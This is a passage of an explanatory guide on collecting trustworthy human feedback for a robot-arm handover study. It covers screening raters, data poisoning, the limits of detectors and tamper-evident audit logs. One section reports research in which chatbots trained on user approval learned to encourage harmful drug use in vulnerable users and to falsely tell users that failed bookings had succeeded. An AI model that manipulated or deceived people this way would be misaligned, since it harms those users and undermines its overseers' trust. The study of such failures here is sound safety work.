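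In a simulated grid world, an agent using this method under attack took the best action 97.72% of the time, the same as an ordinary agent that was not attacked. Outside simulation, though, the number of comparisons is a serious obstacle. With the settings of that simulation, the paper's formulas give roughly 8 trillion comparisons for each behaviour, of which about 5 million, or less than one in a million, could be corrupt. The handover team has 60 answers about wheelchair users.

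Worst-case proofs often require far more data than a method needs in practice, so a version with fewer comparisons might still work, but without the guarantee. It would also be a poor choice for a robot arm, because a method that treats unpopular behaviours as possibly good will keep repeating handovers that people disliked, including some that hurt them. The team should test such behaviours in simulation before anyone stands next to the arm.

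### When the agent learns to exploit approval

All these defences treat a bad answer as a distortion of what people really want. They are much less useful when people sincerely approve of something that harms them and the agent learns to win that approval.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an eight-billion-parameter chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from simulated users. Its behavior was almost entirely good at first, but within a few rounds of training it learned to encourage users who wanted support for taking drugs, because they rewarded it for agreeing. In another task, a booking tool failed without users seeing it, and the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

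The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users easy to influence. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them, and still gave everyone else sensible advice. A cap or a median across all users would probably not have prevented this, because the chatbot adapted its replies to each kind of user, and most of the users it exploited approved of the harmful reply.

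Attempts to fix the problem helped only partly. Adding safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, made little difference to the harmful behaviour, though it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests. When a second model removed harmful conversations before training, the chatbot in the booking task stopped lying about failed bookings but started talking people out of booking at all, which is harder to notice. Models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

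The main weakness of the study is that language models played the users, and Williams and colleagues accept that some of the set-ups were unrealistic. They reply that the danger requires only a small fraction of real people to respond in this way. They also point to a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback made models better at misleading real evaluators about whether the models' answers were correct. Misleading an evaluator is milder than encouraging someone's addiction, but the result shows that the problem is not limited to simulated users.

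OpenAI's sycophantic update may have been a milder case on a live service. More recently, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured manipulation in experiments with people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, covering public policy, finance and health. It measured how often a model used manipulative techniques separately from how much those techniques changed people's beliefs and decisions. The experiments didn't test whether training on approval makes manipulation more likely, but a team could use similar measurements to check an agent after such training.

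Personalisation makes the problem harder, even though it can respect dissent. With a separate policy for each person, the participant with the weak shoulder could have her fast handovers without imposing them on anyone else. But *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which argues for learning individual preferences, acknowledges that a model that knows a user's values and emotional weaknesses can also manipulate her more effectively. Over time, it might even change what she wants, and her ratings, though sincere, would then be a poor guide to whether the agent was good for her.

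Williams and colleagues expect paid raters to be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it. The handover team should try to keep that advantage in the laboratory, where a camera films participants' faces. Some people smile politely when nervous, and an arm that could see their faces might learn to rush them in particular. The team can fit the reward model to the recordings but withhold them from the policy, so that the arm can't adjust its movements to each person's expression.

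A study should also collect some evidence that doesn't depend on approval in the moment. Sensors can record how hard people had to pull before the robot arm let go, and a researcher can ask them the next day whether their wrists hurt.

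## Detecting careless, automated and hostile signals

Even training methods that tolerate bad answers work better when they receive fewer of them, so the handover team should also screen what its participants send. It can check identities before anyone starts, test attention and consistency while people answer, and look for patterns across the group afterwards. The team should use these checks to flag participants for a closer look, not as proof, because many flags are false.

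### Identity and duplicate accounts

Random assignment and influence caps both depend on each person having only one account. An account's good record doesn't guarantee this, because people trade accounts. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people bought and sold worker numbers for Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a crowdwork platform.

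A study with open recruitment can receive a flood of suspect responses within a week. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that launched in September 2025 and collected 32 responses in its first three weeks. In the fourth week the total rose to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of them.

*Imposters, Bots, and Other Threats to Data Integrity in Online Research* (Strickland, Ferketich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 90 articles on such problems. The most common check, mentioned in 66% of the articles, was the participant's internet address or location. The reviewers classed it among the checks that are no longer effective, because people can easily fake a local address. They rated three checks as very effective: confirming personal details, for instance on a video call; asking about things that only the target group would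 know; and comparing a person's answers at different stages. The ratings summarise researchers' opinions of the checks, not how many impostors each one caught.

More effective identity checks are also more intrusive. The handover team's consent form limits its records to choices, times and a participant number, so the team would have to rewrite the form before asking for passports. It would do better to recruit through a platform that has already checked people's identity documents. It can also enrol people in two steps, as *Let's Talk aBOT Scam Online Survey Completions in Health Behavior Research* suggests, sending each person a unique link only after reviewing their screening answers.

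### Gold questions

A gold question has a right answer that the team knows in advance. In the handover study, it could be a pair of clips in which the arm passes the cup safely in one and drops it in the other. A pair showing a slow handover and a fast one would not work, because preferring either is a matter of taste.

Suppose 20 of each participant's 200 pairs are gold questions. Of the thirty online participants, 27 are attentive and get 10% of them wrong, while three answer at random and get half wrong. The team flags anyone with five or more errors. If e is a person's error rate, the chance of a flag is:

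P(flag) = sum over k from 5 to 20 of C(20,k) × e^k × (1-e)^(20-k)

C(20,k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are wrong. The formula gives a 4.3% chance of being flagged for an attentive person and 99.4% for someone who answers at random. On average, the team will flag 1.2 of the 27 attentive people and 3.0 of the three random answerers, so about 28% of the people it flags are attentive. The chance that it flags at least one attentive person is about 70%.

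The threshold makes a large difference:

| Errors needed for a flag | Attentive people flagged | Random answerers flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 13.3% | 99.9% | 55% |
| 5 or more | 4.3% | 99.4% | 28% |
| 6 or more | 1.1% | 97.9% | 9% |
| 7 or more | 0.2% | 94.2% | 2% |

Six looks like a better threshold than five only because the example assumes that everyone is either attentive or guessing. An attentive person using a small, cracked phone might get 20% wrong, and a threshold of five would flag that person 37% of the time. The share of flagged people who are innocent also depends on how many people are careless. If only one of the thirty answered at random, 56% of those flagged at five errors would be innocent.

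Gold questions don't catch a hostile participant who answers them correctly and gives harmful answers elsewhere. For example, the participant can reject the clip in which the arm drops the cup, then pick the riskier approach in every pair involving a wheelchair. The team can make this harder by including gold questions about wheelchair users, but a patient participant will still recognise the obvious ones.

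Attention checks may also affect honest participants. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* cites research in which the checks made people deliberate more, though other research found no effect on answers to rating scales. A team that wants people's first reaction to a moving arm should therefore keep the checks inconspicuous.

### Repeated items and response times

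The team can show a person the same pair of clips twice, swapping their sides the second time, to see whether the person's choices are stable. Someone who always presses the left button will pick a different clip each time.

Repeating a pair can also show whether participants disagree with each other or are individually uncertain, which the scores can't do. If everyone has an 80% chance of choosing the slow handover, each person repeats their first choice only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If 24 of 30 people always choose slow and the other six always choose fast, everyone repeats their choice every time. The check therefore doesn't penalise a consistent minority, but a consistent hostile participant also passes. The options in each repeated pair should differ clearly, because a few repeats can't distinguish a 68% repeat rate from the 50% expected from guessing.

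Response times are useful mainly for detecting answers given too quickly. A participant who answers before both clips have finished hasn't watched both in full. The team should base the time limit on the length of the clips, not the group's average speed, because a person who decides quickly may still have watched everything. Slow answers are weak evidence of carelessness, since the participant may have been interrupted.

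Carley and Price (2021), in *Analyzing a human-in-the-loop's decisions for the detection of data poisoning*, propose tracking a person's consistency and response times, including the time taken on each kind of object. This could show where someone's judgement fails, which is more useful than a single score. For example, if a participant rushes only the wheelchair pairs, the team can set those answers aside and keep the rest.

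### Respondents that are not people

Until recently, many of these checks worked well on automated respondents because the software was crude. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood built an automated respondent from a language model, gave it an invented age, income and education, and had it remember its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks and imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing. When a question asked humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, it typed 17 every time. Newer models have since overtaken the one Westwood used, OpenAI's o4-mini, so a similar system would probably be more capable today.

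Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing a survey is much easier than keeping an account on a recruitment platform, where the account needs a believable history and the company looks for unusual patterns across many studies. They also want researchers to distinguish people who get help from a language model from software that answers without a person. Both points are reasonable. One of the five authors works for Prolific, a recruitment platform with an obvious interest in the question, and another used to advise it. The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

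Estimates of how common the problem is vary enormously:

- Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran surveys with 250 people in mid-2025. They suspected that under 10% on Prolific had used a language model for at least one written answer, against over 80% on MTurk.
- Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, used five tests for software that takes surveys. On Prolific, 6.0% of respondents failed at least one, compared with 41.0% on MTurk.
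- Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study that Prolific funded. It flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk.

The researchers counted different things. Xu and Malkin included people who had only asked a chatbot to tidy their grammar, and they couldn't confirm their suspicions of AI use. In the Prolific study, researchers looked for answers that no human had written. Their tool made no mistakes on 249 test surveys, but Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify the results because the company hasn't released the tool. Still, all three studies point to MTurk as by far the worst source, so a team's choice of platform may matter more than its choice of attention checks.

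Unlike most earlier work, Zhang and colleagues gave their tests to 211 people in person. Only 2.4% of them failed any of the five best tests. More than 16% failed some of the other tests, so those tests would have made a platform look badly contaminated even if everyone on it were honest. The most effective test measured typing, and it alone caught every commercial agent that had only simple instructions.

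One agent got through every time because its designer knew all the tests in advance. It took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to run, for a survey that paid $1, so the researchers think it unlikely that anyone would use such an agent to earn money. But a loss may not deter a hostile participant who wants to change how a robot arm moves. At the handover study's rate of $5, an agent with similar costs would lose only $1.23 per account.

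The handover team can't use the typing test because its online participants only click. The team could ask each participant to type a sentence about one of their choices, but it would then have to add keystrokes to the recorded data listed in the consent form.

Teams that collect written feedback have a harder problem, because a person may be present and still let a chatbot do the judging. The agent then learns the chatbot's preferences, recorded as a human's. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. This figure is at best an upper limit on chatbot use, since people also copy text to translate it.

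*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) reports that existing detectors of machine-written text easily spotted simple use of a language model, but did little better than chance when an agent played a consistent person throughout. Combining clues from all of a respondent's answers worked better, though the researchers accept that someone could instruct an agent to avoid any one clue.

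Prevention may take less effort than detection. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they found no sign that anyone had. Disabling copy and paste on MTurk, by contrast, lowered the quality of the data.

### Agreement with others

The Dawid-Skene method, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, doesn't need questions with known answers. It estimates the right answers and each person's reliability together. Suppose the team asks several people which of two clips shows the arm gripping the cup for longer. The method then works like this:

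1. Take the majority's answer to each question as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each person's answers with those guesses to estimate how often they err.
3. Estimate the true answers again, giving more weight to people who err less.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates barely change.

The full method gives each person a separate error rate for each possible true answer, because someone may notice every long grip but also report a few short ones as long. A simpler version uses one error rate, e. If both answers are equally likely at the start, each vote multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by (1-e)/e.

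Suppose a careful participant with an error rate of 5% says "left", while two careless ones with error rates of 40% say "right". The careful vote multiplies the odds of "left" by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Each careless vote multiplies the odds of "right" by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The odds of "left" are therefore 19/(1.5 × 1.5), or 8.4 to 1, so the method gives "left" a probability of 89% even though most participants said "right". In the next round, the method counts this question mostly as an error by the two careless participants, which raises their estimated error rates.

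A person who guesses is wrong 50% of the time, so their vote multiplies the odds by 1 and has no effect. If someone is wrong 90% of the time, each of their votes counts as evidence for the opposite answer. The method therefore works well against a participant who lies about facts.

The method fails badly with preferences. In the handover example, 24 people always choose the slow handover and six always choose the fast one. The method starts by treating the majority's choice, "slow", as correct, so it rates the six as always wrong and counts their votes as further evidence for "slow". This turns an 80 to 20 split into near certainty, and the participant who needs fast handovers because of her weak shoulder has her votes counted in favour of slow ones.

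The team should therefore use Dawid-Skene only for factual questions. Even there, it relies on most of the first answers being right. If one person controls most of the accounts that answer a question, the method will rate the honest participants as unreliable.

### Sudden changes and unusual influence

A participant may behave well until the team trusts them, or sell the account halfway through. Comparing early and late answers can reveal either change. Suppose someone picks the safe handover in 80 of their first 100 comparisons but only 50 of their last 100. A drop that large would almost never happen by chance if the person were still choosing in the same way.

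Ratings can also change for many innocent reasons, though. People get tired, or notice after fifty clips that slow handovers make the receiver wait. The clips may also have changed. The online half of the study can rule out this last explanation by showing, in random order, clips recorded before training. The laboratory half can't, because the arm moves differently after each update, so ratings that never changed there would be more suspicious.

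The last check, done after training, measures how much each answer or participant affects the reward model. The simplest version is to leave out one participant's answers, retrain the model and compare its scores with the original model's. In the wheelchair example without random assignment, leaving out all of the hostile participant's answers raises the gap in scores from -0.41 to 1.39, while leaving out any single answer changes it by at most about 0.04.

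This helps the team see where to look but doesn't establish motive, since a wheelchair user answering from experience could have just as much influence. The check also works best with a small set of handovers that the team has judged independently, ideally using measurements such as the force on a person's wrist. The team can then see whether someone's influence makes the model better or worse.

### What happened when researchers tested filters

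*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether software could separate helpful users from trolls. The task was to learn from users' labels which chat messages were safe. Half the users were simulated trolls, who typically gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The researchers trained models on part of the data, used them to predict the remaining labels and looked for users whose labels often disagreed with the predictions.

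The trained classifier made errors on 4% of test messages when there were no trolls and 31% when there were. Removing individual suspicious labels reduced the error rate to 19%, while removing all labels from suspicious users reduced it to 23%. Doing both reduced it to 12%, fairly close to the 8% possible if the researchers had known exactly which labels to remove. A person's record is therefore useful, but it is a poor reason to discard everything they sent.

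Only 54% of the examples that the best filter removed were troll data. When there were no trolls, it still removed some helpful users' labels, and errors rose from 4% to 5%.

No filter helped with "gaslight" trolls, who sent only hard-to-recognise unsafe messages and labelled them all as safe. The error rate was 21% with ordinary training and 28% with the best filter. Ju and colleagues suspected that a lack of correctly labelled examples of such messages was part of the problem. The handover team would similarly lack correct labels if only hostile people judged the wheelchair pairs. These are old results from a small model and 200 training messages, so the pattern of failure matters more than the exact figures.

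Checks on raters can't help when the raters are sincere but someone has tampered with the material they judge. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested six standard detectors on pairs of images altered so that raters' sincere choices would mistrain an image generator. When the detectors were set to wrongly flag 1% of clean pairs, none caught as many as 7% of the altered ones. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best caught 23.8%. Human reviewers marked fewer than 1% of the altered pairs as odd.

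If 2% of the handover study's 6,000 comparisons were poisoned and the best detector did equally well on them, the 5% setting would flag about 29 of the 120 poisoned comparisons, along with 294 honest ones. The team records its own clips, so an outsider has no easy way to alter them. A team that downloads images or video from the internet should worry more about their source than about which detector to run.

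### Faces and brain readings

Sensors can mislead an agent without anyone intending it. The brain signals that reach electrodes on the scalp are tiny, and a blink or a clenched jaw produces much larger electrical signals. A loose electrode can also produce a signal that looks like a strong response. With cameras, software can misclassify a squint in bright sunlight as displeasure.

Disturbances do more harm when they vary with the robot arm's behaviour than when they are random. The arm's motors might cause electrical interference that grows with its speed, and the software could learn to classify this as human alarm. To check for this, the team can run the arm beside a dummy head with electrodes attached. If the software still reports displeasure, the signal must come from something other than a brain.

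False alarms can also outnumber correct reports when the event is rare. Suppose the software correctly recognises 80% of the handovers that bother a person and wrongly reports displeasure at 20% of the others. If 10 handovers in 100 are unpleasant, it will find eight of them and raise 18 false alarms, so 69% of its reports will be wrong.

A participant can also deliberately give false signals, by frowning at gentle handovers or tensing their jaw whenever the arm slows down. Someone with access to the computer could change the readings between the sensor and the learner, and no test of the participant would reveal it. The team should restrict access to that connection and check that the readings the learner receives match those the sensor sent.

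A harmless event with a predictable effect, such as the arm stopping short with the cup, can serve as a gold question here. If the readings don't change, the sensor or the software may not work for that person. Comparing readings with button presses also helps, although a calm face can accompany a low rating because many people hide discomfort. The learner should treat a poor signal as missing, because recording it as neutral would teach the arm that the person didn't mind.

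Participants who cooperate can still produce poor readings. Thick or tightly curled hair can make it harder for electrodes to touch the scalp, and facial paralysis can make someone look unmoved. The team should fix the equipment or let such participants use buttons, rather than count them as careless.

### When filters remove dissent

The main objection to screening is that it makes a group look more alike than it is. Any check based on agreement penalises people with unusual needs, and the other checks can penalise people for how they live. Strickland and colleagues note that blocking repeated internet addresses can shut out residents of crowded housing. According to the Association for Psychological Science, a researcher who investigated apparent bots found people abroad who spoke little English. They were taking part for the money, but the same clues would also flag an honest immigrant.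 Hidden instructions meant for software can reach a person who uses a screen reader.

Adding checks makes this worse if a single flag is enough to exclude someone. If the team runs seven independent checks and each wrongly flags 4% of attentive people, about a quarter of attentive people will get at least one flag, or nearly seven of the 27.

This objection rules out automatically excluding people for disagreeing, but it doesn't rule out screening. Without screening, three people clicking at random would count as much as three people with weak shoulders. The team can reduce the harm in several ways.

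A study should set its rules for excluding answers before it collects any, and submit them to the ethics board with its study plan. Otherwise someone could try thresholds of four, five and six errors and keep the one that makes a study arm look best. The rules should separate facts from suspicions. The software can drop an answer that arrived before the clips finished, but a person should review anyone who makes unusual choices or gets too many questions with known answers wrong.

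That reviewer needs more than instinct, because people in research cited by Xu and Malkin were only slightly better than chance at recognising machine-written text. The reviewer should look at several kinds of evidence together, such as repeated pairs and response times, without knowing whether the participant preferred fast or slow handovers. Consistent choices at a normal pace suggest that the participant means what they say, though a hostile participant could also choose this way.

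Flagged participants should get a chance to explain before the team trains on their data. The two-week delay that lets people withdraw could also be used for appeals. The team can tell participants why they were flagged, for example because some answers came unusually fast, without revealing which questions were gold. Someone who didn't make the first decision should hear the appeal, and an explanation such as "I have trouble using a mouse" should normally be enough. The team then records the outcome in its audit log.

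Pay should not depend on agreement with other people or with the reward model. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including those they suspected of using AI. This may attract bots, and paying $5 for each of the podiatry survey's 2,334 responses would have cost $11,670. The handover team avoids this risk by closing recruitment at thirty people. A larger study could withhold payment for proven duplicate accounts, but it should say so in the consent form and allow appeals.

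Finally, the team should train the reward model both with and without the people it excluded and report both results, so that readers can see whether the exclusions hid disagreement. For example, if the filter wrongly removes three of the six people who like fast handovers, the preference for slow ones rises from 80% to 89% and the gap in scores from 1.39 to 2.08.

Comparing results before and after exclusions can still leave the cause of a difference uncertain. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it was to use AI to complete online surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and about 0.86 among people who took the survey in person. After the researchers removed everyone who had failed an AI test, the MTurk average fell to 1.22 and no longer differed significantly from the in-person average. They took this as a sign that AI agents had distorted the result. But some of the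 removed respondents may have been people who used AI because they sincerely thought it was acceptable, in which case the filter removed people who held the minority opinion.

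## Keeping an audit log

Every exclusion, appeal and withdrawal changes the data an agent learns from, and nobody will remember them all a year later. The research team should design its audit log around the questions people are likely to ask. If the robot arm starts to rush wheelchair users, someone will want to know which training signals caused this. A participant may ask which consent form covered her answers. The ethics board may ask who excluded three people's data, or who took over the arm during a session and whether the agent learned from the takeover. All of them will also want to know whether anyone has altered the log.

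### What one entry contains

In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out that tools for tracking experiments record settings, data versions and results in detail but often omit who approved a change and why. They want the log of technical events to include approvals and waivers, each with a named owner, a reason and a scope. For models trained on human feedback, they also want the log to show where the feedback came from, which reward model it produced and which training runs used it.

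The handover team needs more detail than that, because a few answers about a rare situation can change how the arm treats someone. It should log each online comparison twice. The first entry, when the answer arrives, fixes what the participant chose before anyone knows what effect it will have. The second, after the two-week wait for withdrawals and appeals, records what the team did with the answer. A second entry might look like this:

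| Field | Filled entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 17 March 2026, 10:32:07 UTC | When did the agent change? |
| Participant | P-17 | Whose signal was it? |
| Consent | Online form, version 2 | What had this person agreed to? |
| Shown | Clip 412 on the left, clip 977 on the right | What was the person judging? |
| Raw signal | Left, after 4.1 seconds, on 3 March | What did the person do? |
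| Filter decision | Flagged for five errors on gold questions, kept by R4 after appeal | Who decided to use it, and why? |
| Weight | 1 | How much did it count? |
| Checkpoint before | Reward model, part 6: 3f9a... | What was the agent like without it? |
| Checkpoint after | Reward model, part 6: b71c... | What was the agent like with it? |
| Operator | Researcher R2, training software 1.4 | Who ran the training, and with what? |

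An excluded answer also gets a log entry, with a weight of 0 and the reason it was excluded. The team should keep the raw signal exactly as the participant sent it, because if they kept only the filtered data, nobody could check later whether the filter had removed dissent.

The learner fits all 600 comparisons in part 6 together, so their log entries share the same two checkpoints. The team can use the log to narrow a search to those 600 answers, but would have to leave some out and retrain to find the ones responsible.

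Laboratory entries also need the arm's speed and position, any takeover or stop, and the version of the software that turned a facial expression into a score. Participants can change their consent during a laboratory session. If one switches the camera off after the fourth handover, the entries from the fifth onwards should show the change.

### Making alterations visible

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, called a hash. The usual choice, SHA-256, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change gives a completely different one. For example, the hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. The checkpoint codes in the table are the first characters of such hashes.

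Hashing each entry separately would not help much, since anyone who altered an entry could replace its hash as well. A hash chain prevents this by including the previous hash in each new one:

h_0 = H(starting text)

h_t = H(h_(t-1), entry_t)

Here H is the hash function and entry_t is the entry at position t. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, used this formula to log the training of simulated agents. The log also included the hash of the agent before and after every update, so it fixed the sequence of agents as well as the sequence of events.

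Suppose someone changes entry 2,000 of the 6,000 arrival entries from "right" to "left". The hash h_2000 no longer matches its entry. Because the software computed each later hash from the one before it, h_2001 through h_6000 are now wrong too. To hide the change, the person would have to recompute all 4,001 hashes.

A computer can recompute a log's hash chain in a fraction of a second. A system described in *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026), designed for small devices, processed more than 130,000 log entries a second. Someone who controls the whole file can therefore produce a new, valid chain, so a chain alone reveals only changes made by people who can't rewrite the rest of the log. Deleting the last hundred entries is even easier, because the shorter chain is already valid. Ojewale and colleagues' software checks a log by recomputing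 its chain, so it would also pass a log that someone had cut short.

The solution is to give the latest hash to an outsider. Once the outsider holds h_6000, a rewritten chain will end in a different hash and a shortened one will end too early. Entries made since the last deposit remain unprotected, so the team should deposit a new hash at the end of each day of data collection and before each training run.

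The choice of outsider depends on who might be in dispute. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) gives the example of CloudTrail, Amazon's logging service for its cloud customers. Relying on its integrity checks means trusting Amazon, so they don't help if Amazon is a party to the dispute. Likewise, the university's ethics office is a good place to deposit a hash if a student might alter data, but a poor one if an injured participant sues the university. An independent time-stamping service avoids this problem.

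### Proving that one entry is present

Checking entry 2,000 of a hash chain against the deposited hash means recomputing every hash after it. This requires the 4,000 later entries, which belong to other people. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter.

The software hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which reduces 6,000 hashes to 3,000. It repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, is left. Changing any entry changes the root, so the team can deposit the root with the outsider along with the latest hash in the chain.

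To prove that entry 2,000 is present, the team supplies the entry and the one neighbouring hash needed at each level of the tree. The checker recomputes the hashes up the tree and compares the result with the deposited root. Twelve levels can hold only 4,096 entries, so a log of 6,000 needs thirteen, and the proof takes about 13 hashes, or 416 bytes. A log of six million entries would need only 23 hashes.

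The best-known use of this method is a system of public logs for the certificates that identify secure websites. Under the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a log issues a signed timestamp for a certificate, and anyone who has seen the timestamp can later request proof that the certificate is in the log. If the log can't provide it, that is evidence the log isn't working properly. The tree can also be used to prove that today's log contains everything in yesterday's.

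The handover team could copy this by giving each participant a signed receipt at the end of the session. A participant who suspected that the team had dropped her unusual answers could then ask for proof that they were in the log, without seeing anyone else's. The log would also need to record whether the team had used them.

*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) applies Merkle trees to records of model training and stores each tree's root on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers hold copies of. The full log stays off the blockchain and grows with every event, while the root stays the same size. A study with forty participants hardly needs a blockchain, because a time-stamping service can keep a root just as well. The EDPB also advises against public blockchains unless the purpose requires public access.

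### Deleting personal data from a permanent record

Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) note in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, their training materials for researchers and ethics committees, that audit logs improve accountability but create privacy risks. The conflict is sharpest when a participant withdraws. Erasure rights may require the team to delete her answers, but deleting an entry breaks the chain that links the log's entries, just as tampering would.

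The EDPB addresses the same problem in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*, adopted in final form in July 2026. It advises organisations to keep personal data off the chain and to store on it only something that can prove the data existed. It also warns that technical impossibility does not excuse breaking data protection law. A team therefore has to plan for deletion before it makes its first entry.

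One way to do this is to put a salted commitment in the chain. The filled entry above goes into an ordinary database, together with a long random number called a salt. The chain receives only this:

commitment = H(salt, record)

Anyone with the record and its salt can recompute the commitment and confirm that the record is genuine. Someone without the salt can learn nothing useful from the commitment.

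The salt is necessary because the records are easy to guess. Thirty participants, 200 pairs each and two possible choices make only 12,000 combinations, so someone who knew the format could hash them all and see which one matched a given hash. Each record also needs its own salt. If all 6,000 records shared one, deleting it to protect one participant would leave the team unable to check everyone else's records.

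Even a chain of commitments can accidentally identify people. Only ten people visit the laboratory, so an entry timed at 10:32 on a Tuesday points to whoever had that appointment. The exact time should therefore go in the database record, and the chain should contain only the entry number, the kind of event, the commitment and the checkpoint hashes. The team should also choose participant numbers at random and store the identity key, the file that links those numbers to names, in a separate place managed by a different person.

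When a participant withdraws, the team deletes her records, their salts and any backups, then logs the deletion. Her commitments stay in the chain, which can still be verified from beginning to end. According to the EDPB, such a hash counts as personal data while the salt exists. Once the salt is gone, nobody should be able to link the hash to her, if no copy has leaked and the hash function remains secure. *Federated Sovereign Transport Protocol (FSTP)* (2026) similarly separates deletable content from permanent hashes, but leaves open whether this satisfies the law in any particular country.

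The participant's influence on the arm also remains until the team retrains it. Deletion harms everyone else too, because nobody can then confirm what she answered, and a hostile participant could withdraw to destroy the evidence. The team can reduce this risk by keeping a note that identifies nobody, for example that one person supplied 30 of the 60 wheelchair comparisons and always chose the riskier approach.

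Another approach is to make the chain editable. *Redactable Blockchains* (2025) describes hash functions with a secret key that lets its holder change an entry without changing the entry's hash. This might suit a network that has to remove illegal material. In a research study, the key would probably belong to someone on the team, who could rewrite the log undetected, so commitments are the better choice.

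The team also has to decide who can read each kind of record and how long to keep it:

| Record | Who can read it | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity key | One administrator who does not train the arm | When payments, appeals and follow-up questions are finished |
| Films of faces | The researchers who check the expression software | After three years, or earlier if the participant withdraws |
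| Comparisons and salts | The research team and anyone investigating a problem | After three years, or earlier if the participant withdraws |
| Chain of commitments and checkpoint hashes | Anyone with a reason to check the log | When nobody uses the arm any more |

Under these retention periods, if the arm hurts someone in its fifth year, an investigator will be able to see when its policy changed and which checkpoint it was using, but not which answers were responsible. Keeping every answer for as long as the arm is in use would fix that, but participants would have to agree to it at the start. The log should also record who opens it, since a colleague could otherwise browse the films of people's faces without anyone knowing.

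### What existing standards require

No single standard covers a study in which people train an agent. The closest for robots is the "ethical black box", which Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 as a robot's equivalent of an aircraft flight recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a first draft of an open standard for it.

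The recorder described in the draft stores one record about the robot, including the person responsible for it, one about the log itself, and a long series about what the robot senses and does. Each record in the series must contain the robot's clock time and a checksum, a short code for detecting errors. Motor positions, camera images and the robot's decisions, with reasons if available, are optional. The draft suggests recording motors and short-range sensors every two seconds and camera images every ten seconds or less often. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

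This design suits an investigation soon after an accident but is a poor fit for training. A handover can be over in two seconds, and the recorder might overwrite the session in which the arm learned a bad behavior. The draft has no standard field for a checkpoint, though a manufacturer could define its own. The checksum is deliberately non-cryptographic, so it can detect accidental damage but not tampering by someone who alters a record and recomputes the checksum.

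The draft's rule that data may flow only from the robot to the recorder is worth copying, because it keeps recording from affecting the robot's behaviour. Liu tested for such an effect in software by training agents with and without an observer that analysed their logs. The resulting agents were byte-for-byte identical.

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risky situations, monitor the system in use and notice substantial modifications, meaning changes that the original safety assessment did not foresee. The last purpose is particularly relevant to an agent that keeps learning after it is sold. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, the log must also cover each period of use, the database searched, the data that produced a match and the people who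 verified the result. Article 12 does not mention tamper evidence or require a record of each training signal.

Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs it controls for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. A summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Because of the Act's research exclusions, the handover team will usually not have to meet either date, but a company that sells the finished arm might.

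Clinical research has stricter requirements. In the United States, the FDA's rules for electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, require secure, computer-generated audit trails with the time of every action that creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier entry, and the organisation must keep the trail for at least as long as the record. These rules could apply to the handover team if it tested the arm on patients as a medical device.

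The international guideline for clinical trials, ICH E6(R3), has a new section on managing data. Allucent's *Revision of ICH E6(R3)* dates the final text to 6 January 2025. According to *Final ICH E6(R3) Guideline on GCP released*, a summary of the changes, systems should record the first entry and every later change or deletion, with the reason where appropriate. Under the guideline, people should also review the audit trail on a planned schedule, in more detail where the risks are greater.

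That last rule matters as much in agent training as in medicine, because a log that nobody reads regularly can help only after something has gone wrong. The handover team could have someone check all the exclusions and takeovers every week, along with a random sample of ordinary entries.

### What a log cannot show

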